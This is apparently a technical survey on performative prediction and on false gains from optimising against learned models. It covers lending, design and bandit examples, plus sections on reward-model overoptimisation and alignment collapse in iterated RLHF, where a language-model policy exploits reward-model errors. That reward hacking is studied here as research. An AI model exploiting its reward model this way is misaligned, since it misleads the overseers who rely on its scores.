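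Predictions that fall into separate classes can also help isolate the effect of a prediction on outcomes. Applicants just above and just below a cut-off have nearly the same features but receive different predictions, so a jump in outcomes at the cut-off reveals the prediction's effect. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity design*. It measures the effect near the cut-off, and the result applies to everyone only if the prediction's effect does not depend on an applicant's features.

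All three methods also assume that the prediction made about one person does not affect anyone else. This assumption would fail if, for example, a family's loan depended on the credit offered to a relative.

A simpler first step is to test whether predictions have any effect at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign one of two predictions at random and compare the outcomes. If the chances of an outcome in the two groups are a and b, their formula for the minimum size of each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is

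N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

N is about 536 for default rates of 20% and 25%, and about 12,500 for rates of 20% and 21%. With groups of this size, the test detects the effect only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection takes roughly twice as many people. The test also compares averages, so it could miss a prediction that helps some people and harms others equally.

A forecaster can sometimes avoid estimating a forecast's effect by making a separate forecast for each action it might trigger, as when predicting default at a given interest rate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example in which policymakers impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. Distancing always prevents a large outbreak, and one always occurs without it. No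 single forecast can be right, because a forecast above one half leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many. Separate forecasts with and without distancing can both be right if there is evidence about both actions.

### Preparing for the worst response

*Distributionally robust optimization* is a way to choose the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk when the response model may be wrong. Xue and Sun apply it to distribution maps, considering every map whose distribution, for each predictor, has a KL divergence of at most ρ from the fitted one. If the true map is in this set, the true performative risk can't exceed the calculated worst case.

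In a simple example from the paper, the loss is θz, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and z follows a normal distribution whose mean depends on θ. If the fitted mean is 0.4 + 0.2θ and the standard deviation is 1, the predicted risk is 0.4θ + 0.2θ², and the worst case adds a penalty of √(2ρ) × |θ|.

| Radius (ρ) | Chosen θ | Risk if the fitted map is right | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
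| 0.02 | −0.5 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At ρ = 0.02, keeping θ = −1 would have a worst-case risk of 0, so the cautious choice guarantees a small gain. If the response model is correct, that choice gives up a quarter of the predicted gain. At ρ = 0.08, the method leaves θ at 0.

Xue and Sun found the same trade-off in the credit simulation with seven unknown responses. The plug-in choice did better when those responses really were zero, but the robust choice had a lower worst-case risk when they could be moderate or large.

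The radius is hard to choose. Xue and Sun propose setting it from a list of plausible true maps or from a small sample of the population of interest, but a lender may have neither for an untried predictor. Their method also uses the same radius for every predictor, although a fitted response is usually less reliable for predictors far from the deployed ones. A radius large enough for distant predictors can be too conservative for nearby ones. No radius covers a response to which the fitted map assigns zero probability, because the KL divergence is then infinite.

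In *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) retrain a model repeatedly, each time optimizing for the worst case among distributions close to the one expected under the previous model. Under suitable conditions, the procedure converges to a stable model, but not necessarily to an optimal one.

### Testing each step by deploying it

*Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (Du, Xie and Dong, 2026) describes *Performative Trust-Region Optimization* (PTRO), which measures the population's response near the current predictor, takes a limited step and checks the result, without using a global response model. It splits the risk after a step into the same two terms as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, learning and steering. Because the loss function is known, current data can be used to estimate the learning term for any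 step without another deployment. The steering term is the effect of the population's response, so estimating it requires new deployments.

PTRO estimates that effect with *finite differences*. It changes one parameter by a small amount σ, deploys the altered predictor and measures how much the current predictor's loss changes on the resulting data. Dividing by σ gives the slope for that parameter. After doing this for every parameter, PTRO adds the estimated response to the known loss and finds the step with the lowest predicted risk within a certain distance, the *trust-region radius*. It then deploys the result and calculates the *acceptance ratio*:

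(observed reduction in risk + 2e) / predicted reduction in risk,

where e is an allowance for sampling error in each risk estimate. If the ratio reaches a threshold, such as 0.2, PTRO accepts the step. Otherwise it returns to the old predictor and reduces the radius. After an accepted step, the radius grows if the estimated slope is large relative to it and shrinks if not.

Suppose the coin has μ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, and the current predictor is θ = 0.6. Deploying 0.7 raises the chance of heads from 63.2% to 66.8%, which reduces the current predictor's loss by 0.0072, a slope of −0.072. The best step within a radius of 0.1 is then to θ = 0.668, with a predicted loss reduction of 0.0046. The actual reduction is 0.0078. With no sampling error and no allowance for it, the ratio of actual to predicted reduction is 1.7, so PTRO accepts the step.

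This comparison directly checks for false improvement, but it needs precise measurements. In the coin example, it takes about 9,000 flips under each predictor to estimate the reduction with a standard error a quarter of its size. A generous allowance for error would undermine the test, because with e = 0.002, a step with no observed reduction would still have a ratio of about 0.87 and pass easily.

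Du and colleagues prove that PTRO is very likely to reach a point where the slope of the performative risk is at most ε. The guarantee requires a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², and up to about d³/ε⁴ observations per round for d parameters, so halving ε multiplies the total number of observations by 64. Their experiments suggest that the number of observations may need to grow only with d² in practice. Each round also needs d altered deployments and one trial deployment, so a lender with ten adjustable weights would need 11 new deployments for a single update, each long enough for borrowers to respond. PTRO may also reach only a local optimum and miss a much better predictor farther away.

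Du and colleagues used credit and income data with simulated reactions to compare PTRO with methods that assume a particular form of response. All methods had the same total number of observations. One comparison method was a two-stage method that uses plug-in optimization with a linear response. Another was PerfGD, which assumes a known family of distributions.

| Simulated response | Result |
|---|---|
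| Everyone follows the same linear rule | PerfGD and the two-stage method reached smaller slopes than PTRO |
| Two groups follow linear rules in opposite directions | PTRO reached the smallest slope, and on at least one dataset the two-stage method ended with a larger slope than it started with |
| Two groups respond in opposite directions, and the response levels off | PTRO reached the smallest slope |

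A simple response model can fail on these two groups. If they are equally large, their shifts average to zero, so a model of the average shift would predict no response even though everyone is responding. But the results don't show that PTRO beats plug-in optimization in general. Du and colleagues left out the general plug-in method because its performance depends on the chosen family of maps, and a family that allowed for two groups might have done well. They also measured the slope of the risk, which can be small even when the risk is high.

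In a separate test, the acceptance check added little when the radius was fixed. Adjusting the radius mattered more, because rejecting a bad step doesn't help much if the next proposal is just as large.

Other methods need fewer deployments because they make stronger assumptions or have a less ambitious goal. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) also uses finite differences but, according to Du and colleagues, assumes that the population's distribution belongs to a known family. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) does not require the response to be continuous and needs exponentially fewer deployments than an earlier method that also lacks this requirement, but it seeks a stable solution rather than an optimal one.

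PTRO's trial deployments can also harm people. A lender can withdraw a predictor that fails the acceptance test, but by then borrowers may already have paid a higher rate or been denied a loan because of its decisions.

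## Does retraining on the new data correct the error?

Adding the records from deployment to the training data and refitting the model tends to correct overestimates, because the policy chooses the overrated options and their outcomes can then be recorded. Retraining tends to leave underestimates in place, because the policy avoids those options. An overestimate can also persist if nobody records the outcomes or if the model is too simple to fit the old and new data at once.

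### The 100-action example over several rounds

In the first round of the 100-action example, the policy switched to a sparse action with a score of about 1.54 and gained nothing. If each deployment yields 100 new outcomes for the chosen action, its score becomes the average of 101 outcomes. The lucky first outcome then counts for under 1% of the average, so the score falls to about 0.02. The next policy picks the sparse action with the second-highest score, and the same thing happens.

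| Round | Action with the highest score | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sparse | 1.54 | 0 |
| 2 | Sparse | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | Sparse | 0.66 | 0 |
| 4 | Sparse | 0.38 | 0 |
| 5 | Well covered | 0.25 | 0 |

Retraining takes about four rounds to correct the error because, on average, four of the ten sparse actions start with scores above 0.25, the typical best score among the well-covered actions. Someone who looked only at the predictions would see four successes, each smaller than the last, totaling almost 3.6.

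A single new outcome would halve the winner's error on average. But if no outcomes arrive, refitting returns the same model, which again predicts a gain of 1.54.

The policy loses nothing in these rounds because every action is worth 0. If the sparse actions were worth −0.5, about two of them would still score above 0.25, and the policy would lose 0.5 per decision while it tested them. With a million sparse actions, about 400,000 would score above 0.25, far too many to correct one per round. With that many, retraining can work only if an outcome for one action also corrects the scores of similar actions.

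### Why underestimates remain

After four rounds, the policy has not tried the other six sparse actions, and their scores are about 0.6 too low on average. The errors of all ten sparse scores averaged zero at the start and now average about −0.4, because the new data removed the positive errors and left the negative ones.

This can permanently hide a real improvement. Suppose one sparse action has a true value of 0.5. There is a 31% chance that its single recorded outcome is negative. If it is, the policy will almost certainly never try this better action again, because some well-covered action will nearly always have a score of about 0 or more.

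Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that, under many rules for collecting data, the average of each option's results is too low in expectation, unless the results have no effect on how often the option is sampled. Further samples bring a lucky early average back down, but an option with unlucky early results gets fewer samples, so its average stays low. The proof assumes that a higher average makes an option more likely to be sampled again, and that the results of an option that isn't chosen don't affect the choice among the others.

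In their smallest example, someone flips two coins once each, then flips the one with the better result again, or the first coin if they tie. If both coins are fair, the recorded share of heads averages 43.75% for each.

This seems to contradict the optimizer's curse, which makes the chosen option look too good. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, resolve the conflict by separating how an analyst samples options, when the analyst stops, and which option the analyst then reports on. For any option picked in advance, they show that

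bias of its average = −Cov(average, number of samples) / expected number of samples.

If good results lead to more samples, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. Stopping after good results has the opposite effect. For example, someone who flips a fair coin until the first head records 69% heads on average. Choosing the option with the highest average also biases that average upwards, so the net bias can have either sign. At the start of round 2 in the 100-action example, the ten sparse scores are 0.15 too low on average, but the one the policy picks is 1.00 too high.

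### When retraining gets stuck for good

A *greedy* policy always takes the action with the highest current estimate and refits after every outcome. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows when such a policy eventually finds the best action, assuming that the true values belong to a known, finite set of possibilities.

The answer depends on whether a *decoy* exists. A decoy is a false but possible set of values for the actions that gives an inferior action its correct value and makes it the best one. Suppose action A is worth 0.4 and action B is worth 0.6. An analyst who knows that the two values add up to 1 can tell from measuring A that B is better. Without that knowledge, the results for A are also consistent with B being worth only 0.3, which would make A the better action. This second set of values is a decoy, and no amount of data on A can rule it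 out.

Slivkins and colleagues prove that if there is a decoy and the policy starts with one observation per action, the policy has some chance, possibly very small, of choosing the inferior action in every later round. If there is no decoy, the policy's total loss compared with always taking the best action grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The empty subset in Balkanski and Singer's example works like a decoy, since its true value matches the prediction of a model that wrongly ranks it first.

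Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost all problems where the values follow a linear or polynomial function of the action, or where similar actions merely have similar values. When each decision concerns a different person or situation, a greedy policy succeeds if a linear model is correct and the cases are varied enough, because the variety leads it to try different actions. But even then, the policy fails in almost all problems if the model assumes only that similar cases have similar outcomes. Variety therefore helps a flexible model less than a rigid model whose assumptions are true.

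Language models have a version of this problem even though they sample answers at random. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* notes that sampling from the current policy may never produce the best answer if the policy gives it a low probability.

### Retraining only on accepted applicants

Because of selective labels, a lender never finds out which applicants it was wrong to reject. Valdrighi and colleagues show how large the resulting errors can be in an example where nobody changes their behavior in response to the model.

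Each applicant has a feature x, which is +1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the rest. Every applicant would repay a loan. The model predicts repayment with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θx)), where θ can be anything from 0 to an upper limit, say 5. The lender accepts applicants whose predicted probability is at least 50%.

If the lender saw every outcome, it would choose θ = 0, which predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone. That is the best this model can do, because it can't raise its prediction for one group without lowering it for the other. But if the lender starts with θ slightly above 0, it accepts only applicants with x = +1, all of whom repay, and retraining on them raises θ to 5. The model then gives them a 99.3% chance of repaying and everyone else a 0.7% chance.

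The model looks almost perfect on accepted applicants, but its average logarithmic loss over all applicants is 4.51, compared with 0.69 at θ = 0. Further retraining changes nothing, because the lender keeps accepting the same group. A lender that started at θ = 0 would have accepted everyone and stayed there. The upper limit of 5 was arbitrary, so the error can be as large as the range of parameters allows.

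Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to train on rejected applicants as well, using the worst case for their unknown outcomes. Suppose the lender knows that a rejected applicant's chance of repaying lies between l and u. Let ℓ₀ be the model's loss if the applicant would default, and Δ the change in loss if the applicant would repay instead. The expected loss is ℓ₀ plus Δ times the chance of repaying, so its highest value is at l or u. The method uses a smooth function that is never below this worst case and exceeds it by at most log 2:

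ℓ₀ + log[exp(lΔ) + exp(uΔ)].

For accepted applicants, the method uses the recorded outcome.

To find l and u, the method assumes that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying, with the chance changing by at most L per unit of distance between them. If a rejected applicant is at distance d from an accepted applicant whose chance of repaying is α, the rejected applicant's chance lies between α − Ld and α + Ld. With α = 60%, L = 0.15 and d = 1, the range is 45% to 75%. The range narrows as the lender accepts more kinds of applicants.

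Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on US credit scores. It ran for 400 rounds with 100,000 applicants each, and applicants' credit scores shifted in response to the model. The lender's objective included a penalty for scoring Black and white applicants differently. The average width of the ranges soon fell to about 0.1 and ended at 0.08. The method's loss closely matched that of a lender that saw every outcome, and its parameters ended closer to that lender's than those of any other method tested. Training on accepted applicants from the last three rounds did almost exactly as badly as training on those from the latest round alone, because every round left out much the same people.

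The main comparison assumed that the lender knew the correct value of L, 0.15. Setting L 50% too high or too low left the loss at 0.336, although the distance from the fully informed lender's parameters ranged from 0.159 to 0.282. Surprisingly, the distance was smallest when L was too low, but the ranges may then exclude the truth, so the guarantee no longer holds. The simulation was also a favourable test, because repayment depended smoothly on only two features and the sample was large.

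### Why a few random acceptances help

When the cut-off is fixed, L cannot be determined from records of accepted applicants, because repayment could change abruptly just below the cut-off. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore also estimated L from applicants accepted at random. They calculated a cautious upper limit by assuming that repayment followed a logistic curve.

| Random acceptances | Estimated upper limit on L (true value 0.15) |
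|---|---|
| 200 | 0.457 |
| 1,000 | 0.331 |
| 2,000 | 0.287 |
| 10,000 | 0.207 |

Using the estimate from 2,000 acceptances raised the loss by only 0.001, but the parameters ended 0.363 away from the fully informed lender's instead of 0.212.

Random acceptances can also test the model's predictions directly. Suppose a lender would reject 10,000 applicants but accepts 1% of them at random. If 20% of the whole group would default, the lender would take on about 20 defaults in exchange for an estimate of that rate with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Without further assumptions, the lender could not estimate this rate from loans above the cut-off, even with a million of them.

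Uniformly random exploration is slow when there are many options. If 1% of decisions in the 100-action example were random, collecting 100 new outcomes for every action would take a million decisions. Testing only the six neglected actions 100 times each would take 600 decisions.

*Upper confidence bound* methods direct exploration this way by adding a bonus to options with few observations. Adding two standard errors to each score would raise the lowest score among the sparse actions from −1.54 to 0.46, and the highest among the well-covered actions would become 0.45. The policy would therefore try almost all the sparse actions. In simulations by Nie and colleagues with three options, the bias in the best option's average soon disappeared under such a method but levelled off below zero under a greedy policy.

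Pessimism subtracts the same quantity that optimism adds. It makes sense when the next policy will stay in place and nobody will learn from its mistakes. If someone will record the outcomes and act on them, and a bad trial does little harm, optimism makes sense instead.

Slivkins and colleagues note that exploration puts today's users at risk mainly to benefit later ones, which may be unfair, and that a platform can't force its users to try unfamiliar products.

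Some randomness may also help make retraining stable. Cut-offs break the usual convergence guarantee for retraining, because a tiny change in a score can reverse a decision. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* shows that a random mixture of models can be stable even with cut-offs. The lender also sees more kinds of outcomes if the models in the mixture accept different applicants, but stability alone doesn't guarantee that they will.

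### Retraining reward models

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can collect new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether this reduces overoptimisation in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

Wolf and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues had. It had 7 billion parameters, while the policy had 410 million and the reward models being trained had 70 or 160 million. Each of four rounds added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. The researchers varied three parts of the procedure and ran most versions eight times.

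| Part of the procedure | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used for training | All rounds, the latest round, or a sample from all rounds of the same size as one round | Using all rounds worked best |
| Reward given to the policy | The latest reward model, the average or lowest score from all the models, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
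| Starting point for the policy | The original policy, the latest policy, or a blend | The original policy was most reliable |

The gap between the proxy and gold rewards shrank with each round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original passed about 200. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergences regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

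These results help separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data. A reward model trained only on the latest comparisons had no more data than the first one, yet it performed much better at high divergences, so labels from the region the policy had moved into helped. Training on all the comparisons worked better still. A mixed sample of the original size was only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone, which suggests that most of this further gain came from the amount of data.

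Restarting the policy mattered because a policy damaged by overoptimization was hard to repair. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy could not recover from a second bout of overoptimization, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Blending the latest policy with its own starting point improved results steadily on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. Restarting from the original policy avoids carrying the damage forward but discards whatever the policy had learned.

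Wolf and colleagues point out that the performative prediction framework applies here, with the reward model as the predictor and the policy's answers as the population that responds. But the framework's convergence theorem doesn't apply, because a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy.

The judge in this experiment was right by definition. Human judges might be fooled by a persuasive but wrong answer, and retraining on their verdicts would then reinforce the error.

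### When the model cannot fit the correction

Retraining can also fail to correct the error if the model is too rigid to fit the new data. Bastani and colleagues' straight line predicted an outcome of 99.5 at full treatment strength, where the true outcome was 0. If the analyst deploys full strength, collects as many new outcomes as there were old ones, and refits the line to all the data, the prediction at full strength falls to 24.9. Two more rounds lower it to 14.2 and then about 10. Every new outcome was 0, and the old records show an outcome of about 50 at half strength, but the line still slopes upwards, so full strength still ranks first. With a flexible model, full strength would have lost first place after one round.

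In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study a related failure in reward models, which they call *alignment collapse*. The policy exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces those errors. In their small-scale tests, this was most likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent true quality.

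They attribute the collapse to short-sighted optimization. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, although the policy's answers will determine how it changes. A policy that took this into account would maximise

r(y) + g · I(y),

where r(y) is the current score of answer y. I(y) is the direction in which the reward model's parameters would move if y had slightly more weight in the next training set, and g is the direction that raises the average score of the policy's answers. The second term therefore measures how producing y would change future scores.

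The crudest possible reward model gives every answer the same score, equal to the average true quality of the latest answers. Ordinary training with this model doesn't favor any answer over another. The second term equals the answer's true quality minus the current score, so adding it to the score gives exactly the true quality. More generally, the term tends to lower the reward for answers that the model overrates, since accurate labels on those answers would lower future scores.

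Computing the term exactly takes too much computation for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues use an approximation that doesn't require knowing the true quality. It prevented collapse in controlled simulations and in a language model with 1 billion parameters. Their theory assumes that each reward model trains only on the current policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues got better results by keeping all the earlier comparisons, but retraining improved results even when they discarded those comparisons. Retraining can therefore cause collapse, but it usually doesn't.

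Another approach is to update the reward model more often. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) combines small, repeated updates with information from the policy, which takes less compute than retraining the whole reward model.

### Changing a population while learning about it

In the 100-action example, new outcomes were reliable because choosing an action didn't change its value. But when people respond to the model, the new records come from a population the model has changed.

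Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). Rodemann and colleagues treat these changes as responses to a model that assigns job training, although the records contain no predictions. After one round of retraining, they can guarantee with 95% confidence that the model's logarithmic loss on the original population is at most about 0.30 above its training loss. That margin is wide, since predicting 50% for everyone gives a loss of only 0.69.

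Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of the margin, and the 3% who changed account for the other 0.29. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error, but the rest shrinks only if a smaller share of people respond. Repeated retraining can also weaken the guarantee, and if the responses are strong enough, the bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

The first model, trained before anyone responded, therefore has the tightest guarantee. Rodemann and colleagues recommend using it on new populations and using the later records to estimate how strongly those populations will respond.

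This advice would be wrong for the 100-action example, where the first model was the worst, because retraining there adds outcomes for actions that had barely been measured. Rodemann and colleagues consider retraining on the same people after they have changed, so the new data include no types of people that the first sample missed. The theorem also ranks guarantees rather than actual errors, so a retrained model may still do better in practice.

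### Training on a model's own outputs

A generative model can lose rare cases if it is trained on its own outputs without outside labels to correct them. Ilia Shumailov and others call this *model collapse*. Gauthier and colleagues distinguish it from alignment collapse because it comes from gradual drift rather than from a policy that seeks out errors.

Suppose one text in 1,000 is of a rare kind. Each new model trains on 1,000 outputs of the previous one and reproduces their frequencies exactly. The first set of outputs has a 37% chance of containing no text of this kind, and if it contains none, no later model can produce one. By the tenth generation, the chance that the kind has disappeared is about 84%. Many systems also exclude the least likely continuations when they generate text, which removes rare cases faster.

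Keeping the original data limits the loss of rare texts. If one of the 1,000 original texts is of a rare kind, and every training set combines all 1,000 with 1,000 model outputs, that kind always makes up at least one in 2,000 training texts.

The same remedy limits the build-up of sampling error. Suppose each generation estimates an average from n outputs of the previous model, and individual outputs have variance σ². If each new dataset replaces the last, every generation adds σ²/n to the variance of the estimate, so after 100 generations the variance is 100σ²/n. If the developers keep the original data and all later outputs, generation t contributes only 1/t of its noise to the estimate, and the variance is

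(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...),

which never exceeds 1.65σ²/n. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and others found the same contrast in experiments with language models and image generators: error kept rising when generated data replaced the original data, but not when the two accumulated. The original data can preserve only the rare cases they contain, so a region that was empty at the start stays empty until someone collects new observations there.

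## How can a real improvement be told from a false one?

A predicted gain is most convincing when someone has measured the outcomes of the new policy's own choices. Before deployment, an analyst usually must rely on weaker checks, which this section covers roughly from weakest to strongest.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same task with different random starting points or different samples of the data. If their predictions for an option differ widely, the data don't determine its value. This check takes more computing but no new data.

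Widely different scores across an ensemble are a useful warning, but similar scores are only weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose an analyst trains several copies of the 100-action model, each on a random resample of the records. For a well-covered action, the copies' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.1. The winning sparse action has the largest error, but it has only one recorded outcome, so every copy whose resample includes that outcome gives the same score, about 1.54.

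Neural networks trained from different starting points often make different predictions far from the data, but they don't have to. Models that share a wrong assumption can agree everywhere. For example, straight lines fitted to resamples of Bastani and colleagues' treatment data would all wrongly rank full strength first. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) note in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* that ensembles come with no formal guarantee.

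### Rescoring on separate data

Suppose a chemist measures ten designs once each, with a measurement error of standard deviation 1, and every design has a true value of 0. The highest measurement will be 1.54 on average. The chemist then measures that design four more times. The new measurements played no part in the choice, so their average is free of selection bias, but it still has a standard error of 0.5. To detect a real improvement of 0.5 reliably, the chemist would need about 31 new measurements.

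The chemist has to leave out the first measurement, because averaging it with the four new ones would bring back a bias of 0.31. Choosing again also brings back the bias. If the chemist remeasures the top five designs four times each and picks the one with the highest new average, that average will be 0.58 too high.

When measurements are expensive, a second scoring model trained on separate data can rescore the chosen option instead. This works only if the two models' errors are unrelated, which they were not in the refugee example.

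*The random analyst* (2026) studies searches that select on one score and report another. If all the options are equally good and the errors are normally distributed, the remaining bias equals the correlation between the selection score and the reporting error, multiplied by the average highest score in the search. With a correlation of 0.1, the bias is 0.15 standard errors for ten options and 0.49 for a million. A large search can therefore produce a noticeable false gain even when the connection between two models is weak.

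Checking results with a second model can reveal a failure that doesn't show in the first model's predictions. *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a search guided by a model trained on a subset of the available data. Around the 80th iteration, that model's predictions rose sharply, while scores from a separate model spiked briefly and then fell.

### Off-policy evaluation

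*Off-policy evaluation* uses records of the old policy to estimate how well a new one would do. The simplest version multiplies each recorded outcome by its importance weight and averages the results. It doesn't use the scoring model, but it depends on coverage.

In the 100-action example, the new policy always takes the winning sparse action, which the old policy took once in 9,010 decisions. The record of that decision gets a weight of 9,010 and all the others get 0. The new policy's estimated value is 9,010 × 1.54/9,010 = 1.54, so evaluating it on the same records reproduces the false gain exactly.

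A fresh set of 9,010 records would remove the bias, but like the earlier held-out data, it would contain only about one record of the winning action. If the old policy chose its actions at random in the same proportions, the new set would have a 37% chance of containing none, and the estimate would then be 0 regardless of the action's true value.

Off-policy evaluation also assumes that each action has the same results under both policies, so it misses any change in how people respond.

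### Conformal prediction when the model picks the cases

*Conformal prediction* puts an interval around a prediction, using the model's errors on other cases. Suppose an analyst has 99 held-out cases and one new case from the same source. The new case's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. The analyst takes the 90th smallest of the 99 known errors and extends the interval by that much on each side of the prediction. This works for any model, but a bad model gets wide intervals.

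The argument fails when the model picked the new case. In the 100-action example, nearly all the held-out errors come from well-covered actions, so the 90% interval extends about 1.65 on each side of the score. For the winning action, the interval runs from about −0.11 to 3.19. The next outcome of that action falls inside such an interval only about 54% of the time.

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, measured a similar failure on two design tasks. They used ordinary conformal prediction to calculate a minimum value that should hold for 80% of options. The minimum held for random options, but in the worst case, 99% of the options the model ranked first fell below it.

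Fannjiang and colleagues call the underlying problem *feedback covariate shift*, covariate shift in which the new inputs depend on the training data, including its noise.

Their remedy weights each known error. For every training case, it asks how likely the policy would have been to propose that case if the case and the new design had swapped places:

1. Assume a trial value for the new design's outcome.
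2. Remove one training case, add the new design with its trial value, and refit the model.
3. Work out which policy the refitted model would produce.
4. Divide that policy's probability of proposing the removed case by the case's probability under the data distribution. This ratio is the case's weight.
5. After doing this for every case, keep the trial value if the new design's error is no larger than the weighted 90th percentile of all the errors.

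The interval consists of the trial values that pass. Fannjiang and colleagues prove that it contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time, for any model and any amount of data, provided the data distribution gives some probability to every design the policy could propose. The 90% is an average over datasets and designs, so coverage for a particular design may be lower.

Refitting the model so many times is often too slow. With plenty of data, the analyst can instead fit the model once on one part of the data and calculate the weighted errors on a second part. Once the model is fixed, the second part is independent of the policy, so ordinary importance weights are enough.

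### How the intervals become infinite

In this faster version, the new design also has a weight, and because its error is unknown, the method treats that error as infinite. If the new design has more than 10% of the total weight, the known errors have less than the required 90%, so the interval includes every possible value.

Suppose there are 999 held-out cases whose weights average 1. A design then gets an infinite interval, meaning the data can't bound its value, if the policy is more than 111 times as likely to produce it as the data distribution is. In the earlier normal example, this happens for about one in 80,000 of the policy's designs when the policy's mean is 1, 9% when it is 2 and 47% when it is 3.

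Fannjiang and colleagues tested the full method on fluorescent proteins. Two parent proteins differ at 13 positions, and earlier researchers had measured the brightness of all 8,192 combinations, so the true value of every design was known apart from measurement noise. Fannjiang and colleagues fitted a model to 96, 192 or 384 of these proteins and drew designs with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). A larger λ makes designs with high predictions more likely to be drawn.

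In 2,000 trials per setting, the 90% intervals for blue fluorescence contained the true value at most 92.4% of the time, so they were not much wider than necessary. They widened as λ rose and narrowed with more data. At λ = 6, with 96 or 192 training proteins, many covered the whole range of brightness in the dataset.

The intervals also showed when to stop raising λ. For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but beyond λ = 2, fewer designs had an interval entirely above the brightness of one of the parents. For blue fluorescence, the number of such designs kept rising up to λ = 6. Someone using the predictions alone would have chosen a high λ for both colours.

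Fannjiang and colleagues ran a second experiment on the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, with more than 8 million measured sequences. They trained a neural network and used 10,000 held-out sequences to calculate the intervals. Coverage was close to 90% at every λ from 1 to 7. Almost no intervals were infinite up to λ = 4, but more than 17% were at λ = 7.

In these experiments, the researchers knew or could closely approximate both distributions. In other settings, practitioners have to estimate the probability ratios, and errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) proposes a method for ordinary covariate shift that avoids estimating the ratio. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the standard weighted guarantee, like importance weighting in general, assumes that the data distribution could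 produce every new case.

### Choosing a policy with a guarantee

If an analyst calculates intervals for many policies and then picks the one that looks best, the 90% guarantee doesn't cover that choice. Several later methods extend the guarantee to cover it.

Fannjiang and Park (2025), in *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design*, choose among design methods and their settings. For each one, they estimate the average value of its designs as

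average prediction for the designs + weighted average of (true value − prediction) on held-out data.

If the predictions average 1.2 and the weighted errors average −0.5, the estimate is 0.7. The method then tests whether the true average reaches a chosen target. To allow for the number of tests, it divides the permitted error rate by the number of settings. With 101 settings and a 10% error rate, each setting must pass at about the 0.1% level.

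Fannjiang and Park tested their method on a protein for which earlier researchers had measured all 160,000 variants at four positions. For most targets, selecting settings by the model's predictions alone chose at least one failing setting in every trial. Forecasts calibrated on held-out data did just as badly, because the calibration ignored the shift towards the new designs. Their method kept the share of trials with a failing setting below its 10% limit for every target, although it selected nothing in more of the trials as targets became more ambitious. An adapted version of conformal prediction was so conservative that it never selected anything.

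A second task, designing RNA molecules, required estimating the probability ratios. With these estimates, the error rate exceeded 10% for all but the easiest targets, although the settings that failed usually missed their target only slightly.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for deciding how far a new policy should move from a safe old one. The method caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the old policy's, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It starts with a small β and raises it step by step, each time estimating the risk from weighted records and adding an allowance for the worst possible result on the next case. It stops at the last β before the estimate first exceeds the user's limit. Choosing the boldest policy that looks safe would instead favour policies whose risk the data happen to understate.

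This method can set the strength of a restriction without first deploying a range of policies. In a test on artificial sequence-design problems, more than 80% of an uncontrolled policy's proposals soon became infeasible. The method kept this rate under control, and moderate limits slightly improved the best design found, probably because fewer evaluations went to infeasible proposals. However, the guarantee covers only the chosen risk and not the reward, so a policy can stay within its risk limit and still be no better than the old one.

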